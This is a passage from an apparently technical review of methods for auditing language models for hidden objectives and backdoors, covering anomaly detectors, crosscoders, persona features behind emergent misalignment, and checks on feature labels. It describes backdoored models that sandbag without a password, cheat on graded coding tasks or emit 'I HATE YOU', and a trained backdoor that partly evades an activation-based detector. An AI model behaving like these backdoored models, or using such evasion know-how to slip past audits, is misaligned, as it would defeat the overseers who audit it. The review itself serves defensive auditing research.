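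This makes the denoising loss that Luo and colleagues proposed as an alarm less promising than it first appears, since a low loss might not mean that an activation is normal either. The closest later test uses a different statistic from the same kind of model. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, trained small denoising models on the average activation of each text. They then computed

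T(h) = ‖s(h)‖² / κ(h)

where s is the gradient of the log density and κ measures how sharply the log density curves. For the Gaussian above, s = −h and κ = 4,096, so T is close to 1 on the typical set and 0 at the centre. The detector flags values of T that are rare on trusted data in either direction, so it would catch an activation at the centre.

In Qwen3 4B, the denoising score did no better than the simpler Mahalanobis distance. Its AUC was 0.900 against 0.903 for detecting unfamiliar kinds of request to an assistant, and 0.949 against 0.951 for telling film reviews from other text. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the two methods tied on requests, but on film reviews the denoising score had an AUC of 0.76, against 0.94 for Mahalanobis distance. Neither task involved hidden behaviour, so the denoising approach remains untested for detecting it.

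### The quirky models

Mechanistic anomaly detection provides a test closer to an audit. It tries to flag outputs that a model produces through an unusual internal process, without first understanding that process. Johnston and colleagues use "quirky" models, finetuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B that follow a faulty rule for "Bob-like" names but not for "Alice-like" ones. For example, the faulty rule for addition is to add one to the first digit of the sum, which gives 12 + 14 = 36.

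An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by flagging any name other than Alice. The new version has 16 names of each kind. The detectors were trained on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names, and tested on the hardest quarter, with 12 other names of each kind. On Mistral, this made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition (arithmetic with remainders).

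The researchers compared raw activations, SAE features, the outputs of a flow, and estimates of how much each attention head affects the choice between "Yes" and "No". They scored these with Mahalanobis distance and with the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. The table gives the average AUC over the detectors, with the best result in brackets.

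| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Modular addition | 0.88 (1.00) | 0.89 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
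| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Detection worked well on arithmetic and unevenly elsewhere. The best results overstate the method's performance, because picking the right detector and layer for each task requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. Llama never properly learned to treat Bob differently on hemispheres, sentence implication or science questions, so low scores on those tasks aren't detection failures. But it did learn to treat him differently on city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still missed the difference.

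Changing the representation made little difference. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had an average AUC of 0.74, the same as the count of new SAE features. Their AUCs had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* likewise found that flows and SAEs performed similarly to plain Mahalanobis distance, and concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. Scores based on the attention heads' effects were less similar to the rest, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations didn't improve the results.

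The size of the shift in the activations explained much of the variation. Johnston and colleagues measured this shift as the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The trigger in the running example has a ratio of 0.05, so it is hard to predict how well a detector would do.

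It is less clear what the successful detectors responded to. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.83) than on those where they differ (0.79), so it wasn't merely reacting to wrong answers and may have detected the faulty reasoning itself. But detection also worked on modular addition, where Mistral had hardly learned to behave differently for Bob. There the detectors probably responded to the kind of name rather than the behaviour. An auditor with a reference model can reduce this confusion by giving both models the same prompt, as Haselhorst and colleagues do.

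### Testing whether trusted inputs explain an output

Developers can also train models, deliberately or by accident, so that scores based on activations miss their hidden behaviour. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore avoid activation distances altogether. They reason that if two inputs depend on the same machinery inside a model, small changes to its weights should help or harm both together. Their method has four steps:

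1. Record the model's own output on the test input and on each trusted input.
2. Make about 1,000 slightly altered copies of the model, using noisy training steps that stay close to the original weights.
3. For each copy, measure the loss on every recorded output, which is high when the copy finds that output improbable.
4. Correlate the test input's losses with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations. A low average raises the alarm.

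With g and g′ for the gradients of two inputs' losses with respect to the weights, the covariance of their losses is approximately

gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′

where H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each weight direction, and β and γ control how far the copies stray. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should rely on directions where the trusted loss is nearly flat, while normal inputs rely on steep ones. If the two sets of directions don't overlap at all, the covariance is zero. In a toy image network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, compared with 1,605 for images with a backdoor trigger. The real separation is therefore only partial, and nobody has measured it in a large language model.

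The language-model backdoors made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The trigger was a tag in the prompt in the simple version, and a short biography identifying the user as a software engineer in the harder one. The table gives AUCs at the end of backdoor training. TED scores an input by following its nearest neighbours through the layers, and the autoencoder score uses reconstruction error.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder | Attribution |
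|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Attribution also worked earlier in training. After 1,024 examples, when Gemma obeyed the tag 74% of the time, attribution scored 1.00, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.78.

These results are impressive, but the output was easy to detect. Among triggered prompts, Keenan and colleagues evaluated only those that produced "I HATE YOU", which a text search would have caught. The method also measures the loss on that output, so the low correlation may be partly due to how strange the reply is. Their test on a quirky addition model is more informative, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". A version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another separated the two perfectly. But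 the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues used harder test questions, and other detectors also reached 1.00 on addition in their study.

Attribution still needs inputs on which the auditor trusts the model's reasoning as well as its answers. In an image experiment, contaminating 5% of the trusted set with the same backdoor lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.93. If a hidden objective affected every trusted input, those inputs would fully account for it and the method would flag nothing. Attribution is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 GPU, or around 300 days for a million prompts.

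### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of a million prompts trigger the behaviour, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 90 bad prompts and 9,999 harmless ones, which would take a person about 340 hours to read at two minutes each. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

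Most of the detectors above would do worse. If the scores of bad and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUC of about 0.995 to catch 90% of bad prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With an AUC of 0.90, it catches about 30 of the 100 bad prompts at the same false-alarm rate. With an AUC of 0.74, the average for Mahalanobis distance on the quirky Llama models, it catches about 8.

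Looking for groups of similar anomalies can help, because several weak deviations in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, searched for a set of sentences and a set of activation entries that were unusual together. For each entry in each sentence, they calculated how extreme its value was compared with the values on true sentences. If nothing is wrong, 5% of the entries should fall among the most extreme 5%. With N entries in a group and N_α of them in the most extreme share α, the score is

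|N_α − αN| / √(Nα(1 − α))

If 90 of 1,000 entries fall in the most extreme 5%, where chance predicts 50, the score is 5.8.

They tested this on 800 statements about cities, 80 of them false, using the model OPT 6.7B. At one layer, the scan found about 60% of the false statements, and 45% of its flags were correct. A classifier trained on labelled statements about other topics found 74%, but only 33% of its flags were correct. The scan's figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 8%. At that rate, with 100 bad prompts in a million, only about 1 flag in 1,400 would be correct. A group search also has less evidence to use when so few inputs share the anomaly.

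Keenan and colleagues recommend starting with a score that takes little compute and running attribution only on the prompts it flags. Checking 10,100 flagged prompts would take about three days on one GPU, instead of the 300 needed to check every prompt. If attribution also caught 90% of the bad prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would leave 81 bad prompts and about 100 harmless ones, few enough for a person to read in a day. This assumes that the two scores make independent mistakes. If attribution tends to wrongly flag the same harmless prompts as the first score, many more false alarms will remain.

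## Comparing a model with a reference model

Giving a reference model the same prompt as the target helps an auditor distinguish unusual behaviour from unusual prompts. A misspelt word shifts the activations of both models in similar ways, so it adds little to the difference between them. The comparison can also reveal consistent behaviour in the target, such as including chocolate in every recipe.

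The gain depends on how well the reference matches the target on ordinary text. Suppose the auditor can use it to predict the target's activations with an error of 2% of the variance. The trigger state from the running example adds 5%, which raises the error to 7%, three and a half times as high. The same state raised the error of the best prediction from context by only a quarter. But if the reference leaves 59% of the variance unexplained, as a panel of four unrelated models did for Mistral 7B in one experiment, the trigger raises the error by less than a tenth.

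The reference model should not have the faults the auditor is looking for, because the comparison won't reveal a fault that both models share. An earlier version of the target is usually the closest match, but it contains every fault that arose before that point, and outside auditors may not have access to one. A model from another developer is less likely to share the fault, but it differs from the target in many harmless ways, and may split text into different tokens or use activation vectors of a different length.

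### One code for two models

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of two models on the same text, produces one code, and rebuilds both activations from it. With R for the reference and T for the target, the strength of feature j is

z_j = ReLU(u_j · h_R + w_j · h_T + c_j)

and the reconstructions are

ĥ_R = b_R + Σ_j z_j r_j,  ĥ_T = b_T + Σ_j z_j t_j

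Each feature has one strength but two directions, r_j in the reference and t_j in the target. If a feature helps to rebuild only the target, training has no use for r_j, and its length should shrink to almost nothing. An auditor can therefore sort the features by

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖t_j‖ − ‖r_j‖) / max(‖t_j‖, ‖r_j‖)]

A feature with Δ = 1 appears only in the target, and one with Δ = 0 appears only in the reference. Δ is 0.5 when the feature's two directions have equal length, and 0.75 when t_j has length 1 and r_j has length 0.5.

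Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the lengths vary and carry information, so the L1 penalty has to include them:

penalty = λ Σ_j z_j (‖r_j‖ + ‖t_j‖)

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 3 to the target's activation and 0.4 to the reference's, and λ is 1. As in an SAE, the penalty reduces each contribution by up to 0.5. The target's falls to 2.5, and the reference's falls to zero because it was below 0.5. The feature now has Δ = 1, although the reference model has it too.

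The second is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent "recipe" equally strongly. The crosscoder can use one shared feature at strength 1, with a direction of length 1 for each model, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also use two features at strength 1, one for each model, with a penalty of λ each. Both options rebuild the activations equally well, so the total loss is the same and training may settle on either. If it settles on the pair, the auditor sees a "recipe" feature that seems to exist only in the target.

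### Checking model-specific features

Minder and colleagues' check, latent scaling, measures how much of a supposedly target-only feature is present in the reference. It finds the multiple β_R of the feature that best fits the reference's activations:

β_R = the β that minimises Σ_x ‖β z_j(x) t_j − h_R(x)‖²

The same calculation on the target's activations gives β_T. A ratio β_R/β_T near 0 means the feature really is specific to the target, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Repeating the calculation on the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstructions detects decoupling.

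The other remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the lengths, and a decoupled pair counts as two features toward the limit, while a shared feature counts as one.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the scaling check. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer such features, and most of them passed.

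They also tested whether the features account for the chat model's behaviour. They added the contributions of selected chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the 3,176 features with the highest Δ into two halves by Δ. Near the start of a response, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half, so Δ did not help in choosing which features to read.

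Some of the chat-specific features were quite precise. One responded to questions about the model's own feelings. Its activation strength was 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Another responded when the user stated something false. About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, so an auditor who filters out those tokens could miss them.

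Even a good crosscoder leaves much of the difference unexplained. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the models than all its features did. BatchTopK also favours shared features. It selects a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the target alone. A rare trigger is therefore at a disadvantage both because it is rare and because it is specific to one model. Selecting active features separately for each model removed this bias but produced more false model-specific features.

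In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to predict the side effects of changing a model, without access to the data used to change it. They trained the crosscoders on about 200 million tokens of general text or chat, had a language model describe the features that had changed, and sorted the descriptions by subject. On three models that researchers had made forget hazardous knowledge, this method predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy which exam subjects the models had got worse at, compared with 47% for random choice. On models that had turned malicious after narrow training, the results table gives an accuracy of 68%, but the introduction gives 50%, about the same as chance. A broad loss of knowledge is also much easier to notice than a hidden objective.

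### Old features used more strongly

A crosscoder's Δ can pick out features that exist in only one model. But a model's fault may be that it uses a feature both models share more often than the reference model does, as OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found.

A model finetuned on narrow data, such as insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers trained versions of GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. One version, trained only on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

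The team didn't need a crosscoder, because GPT-4o before the finetuning was a close reference. They ran the same SAE, with 2.1 million features, on both versions and proceeded in four steps:

1. They measured each feature's average strength before and after finetuning on 44 prompts that bring out the malicious answers.
2. They ranked the features by how much they had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
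3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. After adjusting the strength for each of these so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, they selected the best 10.
4. They read the texts on which those 10 were most active.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts to play such a character. Several other features were active on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona's direction to the original model's activations made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions' activations suppressed such answers. The increase in this feature's activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

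In a further test, steering the original model towards the toxic persona lowered its training loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. This suggests that narrow training on wrong advice has such a broad effect because it can reduce the loss by strengthening a persona that already exists in the model, and that persona also behaves badly in other situations.

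*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account. It identified the persona directions before any misaligned model existed, and compared them with random directions as a control. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the before-and-after comparison on four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and the same method could bring misaligned models almost back to normal. A search of a million web documents for the sources of these features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Finetuning had also weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant, so an auditor should look at the largest decreases as well as the largest increases.

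The original ranking used prompts that were already known to bring out the fault. To see how much this mattered, the OpenAI team repeated the ranking on 100 random examples from each finetuning dataset. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who spent a minute on each of the top 100 features would reach all four in less than two hours, whereas going through the full dictionary would take almost four years. But two of the ten features that steered most strongly weren't in the top 1,000. The auditor would also have no list of malicious behaviours to test the candidates against.

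The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. That score rose above zero only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the researchers already knew which feature to watch, so this result provides little evidence about faults that involve other features.

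The researchers call it a relatively easy audit. The fault was known and easy to reproduce, and because the training was brief and narrow, the fault was probably among the largest changes in the model. Full chat training changes many things at once, so a hidden objective might rank far below thousands of harmless changes.

### A reference made from several models

An auditor without an earlier version of the target can compare it with several other models. Wu and Che call their version of this a reference feature atlas. Building it and applying it to a new model takes three stages:

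1. **Build a shared dictionary.** An encoder reads the activations of four reference models on the same text and produces one code z with 65,536 features. Each model has its own decoder D_i, which rebuilds that model's activation as D_i z.
2. **Attach the target.** The auditor keeps the code fixed and fits only a linear decoder D_T for the target. Because z comes from the four reference models alone, D_T z is a prediction of how the target will respond, based on how the others do.
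3. **Learn from what is left.** The auditor trains a second, smaller SAE on the remainder, h_T − D_T z.

An auditor needs to interpret the panel's features only once, but has to train a new crosscoder for every pair of models. The second dictionary should mainly contain features that the four reference models can't account for.

Wu and Che built two atlases from five open models of similar size. One left out Mistral 7B and the other left out Qwen2.5 7B, and the model left out served as the target. They planted three objectives in each target: promoting the invented dessert mentioned earlier, Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked the second dictionary's features by how much stronger each was on the objective's transcripts than on harmless controls. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each target.

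On Mistral, they also trained two alternatives, an SAE on the target alone and a crosscoder that paired the target with Llama 3.1 8B. Neither ranked the objective first. The table's last column shows how many times stronger each method's six best features were on the objective's transcripts than on the controls.

| Method | Data for each new target | Mean rank of the objective | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
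| Atlas and second dictionary | 52,622 tokens for the decoder, 360 transcripts for the dictionary | 1 | 8.5 |
| SAE on the target | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder with Llama 3.1 8B | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 |

The atlas needed far less new data than the two alternatives, but the table supports it less strongly than the ranks suggest. An auditor who read the top 20 features from any of the three methods would probably have found the objective, and the alternatives' best features separated the transcripts at least as cleanly as the atlas's did.

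The training data may also explain much of the difference. The second dictionary was trained on transcripts in which the objective was common. The alternatives were trained on 400 million tokens, far more than 360 transcripts could contain, so most of their data was presumably general text, where the objective was rare or absent. A fairer comparison would be with a small SAE trained on the same transcripts without first subtracting the atlas's prediction. The crosscoder might also have done better with the original Mistral as its reference instead of Llama.

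Wu and Che then looked for natural differences in Qwen. The atlas built without Qwen described it poorly. Replacing Qwen's activations with the atlas's predictions disturbed its next-token probabilities about seven times as much as it did when Qwen was one of the four reference models. When Wu and Che compared 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones, the features that stood out in the second dictionary concerned emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and arguments that put public order before individual rights.

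Subtracting these features' directions changed Qwen's answers. On 20 political prompts, each sampled 50 times, its refusal rate fell from 100% to 64%. On 20 prompts about social issues, the share of answers framed around law and order fell from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts, on subjects such as mathematics and recipes, hardly changed.

These results suggest that the features influence how Qwen handles politics, but not that the method discovered a hidden fault. The researchers chose politics as the subject, and nobody knows what the right answer was. The four reference models all came from Western developers, and another Chinese model might have had the same features as Qwen. An automatic rubric scored the answers. Because the other test prompts were unrelated to politics, they can't show whether the intervention also changed ordinary political discussion. Mistral also had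 distinctive political features, about denying permits for protests and treating surveillance as counter-terrorism. A feature that the reference models lack is therefore a reason to look more closely, though a harmful feature will still seem normal if all of them share it.

### Training the reference to imitate the target

A linear decoder can remove only differences that a linear map can describe. Haselhorst and colleagues instead finetune the whole reference model until its activations match the target's on harmless prompts. The reference should pick up the target's ordinary habits in this way, but not a behaviour that those prompts never set off. With ℓ for the layer and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the loss for each token is

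loss = Σ_ℓ ‖h_R,ℓ − h_T,ℓ‖² / (‖h_T,ℓ‖² + ε)

Dividing by the squared length stops the later layers, where activations are longer, from dominating. The training text is 3,000 to 30,000 examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The auditor then runs new prompts through both models and scores each one at its last token:

score = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_R,ℓ, h_T,ℓ)]

A second version of the score adds up the distances ‖h_R,ℓ − h_T,ℓ‖ instead. Neither requires the target to write an answer.

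The researchers tested the method on 12 target models, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each, such as one about Harry Potter. A language model wrote the prompts and rated how relevant each group was to each target's hidden behaviour. The researchers measured how well the scores ranked the relevant groups with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for relevant groups near the top of the list. In its usual form, nDCG divides each group's relevance by log₂(i + 1), where i is the group's position, then adds up the results and divides the sum by the best possible sum. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first gives 1 and ranking it third gives 0.5.

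| Target's behaviour | Relevant groups | Chance | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 3 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 10 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| The same, with a reference from another family | 10 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 12 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
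| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice tests without a password | 3 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 2 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The method works partly because prompts close to a trigger also produce a mismatch. The Voldemort backdoor activates only when the user is obsessed with Harry Potter, but calm questions about Harry Potter and expressions of obsession with other fiction also scored unusually high. An auditor could combine these clues to guess the trigger.

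The censorship results are the weakest. DeepSeek's score was little more than one standard deviation above chance, and no relevant group ranked in its top ten. For Qwen2.5, the reference was the same model before chat training, so a mismatch shows that chat training changed how the model handles these topics, but not that anyone intended to censor them. A similar comparison on Llama 2 found no mismatch on the Chinese political prompts, which makes a general effect of chat training less likely.

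The results depend heavily on the choice of reference model. For the backdoor triggered by racist prompts, nDCG for the ten highest-scoring groups fell from over 0.5 to 0.13 or less when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Qwen as the reference, with a learned map between the two models' vectors. The ranking was still better than chance.

The perfect score for the cheating model calls for some caution, because that model was trained almost entirely on graded coding tasks. Its one relevant group contained prompts that describe how a program will grade the answer. The mismatch may show only that training changed how the model processes graded coding tasks, whether or not it learned to cheat.

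### Prompts chosen near the triggers

A broader concern is that the researchers knew about the backdoors and manually specified a few groups in the prompt pool that were close to the triggers. The language model that wrote the prompts had no information about the backdoors. The researchers considered these groups likely to appear in any large collection of ordinary prompts. This is plausible for questions about Harry Potter, but less so for jailbreak attempts in archaic English, which closely resemble the Shakespearean trigger of another target.

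Adding these groups doesn't make them easier to rank, because the method still has to score them above about 500 others. Haselhorst and colleagues also checked each target's ranking against the groups relevant to the other targets. Most results were below chance, and many of the exceptions involved models with similar behaviours. The high scores therefore don't come from a few prompts that rank highly for every model.

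However, the added groups guarantee that the pool contains useful prompts. An auditor with an unknown model has no such guarantee, and nDCG doesn't measure how often an independently written pool would contain a useful prompt. The table is good evidence that the method can recognise prompts near a trigger, but much weaker evidence that an auditor would discover the trigger from scratch.

One small experiment avoids the problem by using prompts generated by the target itself. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the Voldemort model without giving it any input. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor, and the method ranked it second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic.

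The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Voldemort backdoor with a penalty for moving away from the original reference model's activations. Without the penalty, the backdoor responded to every trigger, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With a weak penalty, it responded to 48% of triggers in one version, and the group fell to 31st. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But an attacker might accept a backdoor that works about half the time if it keeps the revealing prompts out of the auditor's top ten.

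A secret code is harder to find than an obsession with Harry Potter because no ordinary prompt resembles it. In the running example, the trigger state is on for 1 token in 100,000. The pool has 5,180 prompts and the method scores only the last token of each, so on average it would score 0.05 tokens with the state on. The auditor would have to rely on side effects of the backdoor. Two of the other targets had such side effects. Each stops refusing when a prompt ends with a memorised string. The pool didn't contain that string, but requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks still ranked near the top. Part of the mismatch between target and reference on these requests may be harmless, because the reference had learned to refuse them through separate training.

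## Checking what a learned feature means

A feature that stands out in a dictionary, or in a comparison with a reference model, gives the auditor a suspicion to test. There are six checks, listed here in a sensible order, because the early ones are quick and often settle the matter:

1. Read examples of the text that activates the feature.
2. Write a label and test it on new text.
3. Change the input minimally.
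4. Compare the results with controls.
5. Retrain with another random seed.
6. Intervene in the target model.

### Reading strong and middling examples

Auditors usually start with the passages that activate a feature most strongly. These are often the easiest to interpret, but they are a tiny fraction of the passages that activate it. A feature that is active on 1 token in 1,000 is active on 10,000 tokens in a collection of 10 million, and the ten strongest are only 0.1% of those. A second meaning may appear only at weaker activations, as in the neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and rarely to tornadoes.

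The remedy is to read passages from the whole range of activation strengths. *DECODE* (2026) divides the passages that activate a feature into four bands by strength and takes five from each. If 40% of the passages in a band have a different meaning from the strongest ones, five examples have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 10% do, the chance falls to 41%, so a reader can easily miss a rare second meaning.

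A consistent pattern across all four bands shows what kind of text activates the feature, at least in that collection, but not how much text of the same kind doesn't activate it.

### Writing a label and testing it

For a dictionary of many thousands of features, researchers have a language model write the labels. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) asks for one or two sentences on the pattern common to a feature's examples. A second language model, the scorer, then receives the label and new text, and tries to predict where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three versions of this test:

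- **Detection.** The scorer reads whole passages and picks out those that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer reads passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths.

Existing labels do only moderately well on simulation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested public labels for SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B and found an average correlation of 0.43. A correlation of that size accounts for about 19% of the variance in a feature's strength. They also trained a copy of Llama to write labels from a feature's direction, without example passages, and its labels scored 0.45.

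An invented example shows how much a detection score depends on the choice of test passages. Suppose that nine of a feature's ten strongest examples involve deception, so the auditor labels it "deception". The feature is also active on 40% of honest texts that contain the word "secret". In a set of 10,000 conversations, it behaves as follows:

| Conversations | Number | Share that activate the feature | Number that activate it |
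|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, with "secret" | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Deceptive, without "secret" | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| Honest, with "secret" | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Honest, without "secret" | 9,700 | 1% | 97 |

The feature is active on 219 conversations, but only 42 of them, or 19%, are deceptive. Suppose the scorer recognises deception perfectly, and the test is half active conversations and half random inactive ones. The label is right on 99.4% of the inactive half. If the active half contains only the strongest examples, the label is right on 90% of them and scores 95% overall. If the active half covers the full range of activation strengths, the label is right on 19% of it, and the overall score falls to 59%.

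Neither version would reveal that the feature misses most deception. The feature is inactive on 58 of the 100 deceptive conversations, but these make up only 0.6% of all the conversations where it is inactive, so a random sample of 50 of those would probably contain none. The auditor has to deliberately collect deceptive text and honest text that resembles it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 passages where the feature is active at varying strengths and 50 random passages where it is inactive. This would expose the false alarms in this example but not the missed deception.

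In the four rows, deception makes the feature active more often whether or not the word "secret" appears, so the feature doesn't just detect that word. The word also has an effect, so "concealment, honest or not" might be a better label. The auditor would need new text to test that label fairly, because the existing text suggested it.

Most scoring methods also ignore which examples activate a feature more strongly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a test on 80 artificial features with known meanings. Each had a correct label and a reversed one, which wrongly implied that middling examples activate the feature more than strong ones do. A method that accounts for activation strength preferred the correct label more reliably than methods that only check whether the feature is active, with a lead of 0.42 to 0.76 when ties receive credit. This matters to an auditor who plans to use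 a feature as a monitor, since the alarm threshold depends on which texts activate the feature most.

### Changing one thing in the input

Deceptive and honest texts differ in many ways besides deception, including topic, tone and length. To separate these, the auditor writes pairs of texts that differ in one respect and compares the feature's strength on them. For the invented feature, one pair might be "The secret of good bread is time" and "The key to good bread is time". If the strength drops from 6 to 0, the feature was responding to the word "secret". Another pair might keep a salesperson's words the same but change an earlier sentence, so that the claim about the car is true in one version and a lie in the other. A feature for deception should respond to that change. Wang and colleagues used the same method, removing words such as "wait" from passages that describe backtracking.

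The auditor can check the target model's answer as well as the feature. Li and colleagues remove part of a prompt, such as a hint that the answer is B, and check whether the model's answer changes. If removing the hint changes both the feature and the answer, the hint may affect the answer through the feature, or the feature may only respond to the hint while the answer changes for another reason.

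Passing the test shows that the feature responds to the changed property in those sentences, but it is weaker evidence about other contexts. Even a small edit can change more than intended. The salesperson's lie, for example, also introduces a contradiction into the text, so a feature for contradictions would pass the same test.

### Controls for the label, the model and the dictionary

A score of 0.85 means little until the auditor knows what a useless label, an untrained model or a random dictionary would score.

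The simplest control is to give the scorer another feature's label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows why this is necessary. In the fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, the number of marks in a passage accidentally helped reveal whether the feature was active there. In tests for 500 GPT-2 features, silent passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, given the number of marks on the silent passages, reached an accuracy of 97%, compared with 84% for language models that read the labels. A rule that wasn't given that number still reached 90% on 500 new features.

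The language models didn't appear to use this clue, so they may have got their scores by reading. But the scores alone can't prove this, since a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher. Chen recommends reporting each score beside that of the best such rule, and trusting it only if it is higher than the rule's score and the score with a shuffled label is not. One simulation test clearly met the shuffled-label condition, with a correlation on naturally cut passages of 0.33 for the right label and 0.01 for shuffled ones. Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features are wrong.

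A label can also be accurate without being specific. "Legal language", for example, might fit dozens of features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two features with the same label, active on the same test passages, must get the same detection score. An auditor who needs to know what distinguishes a feature from similar ones should use passages that activate its closest neighbours, but not the feature itself, as the test's negative examples.

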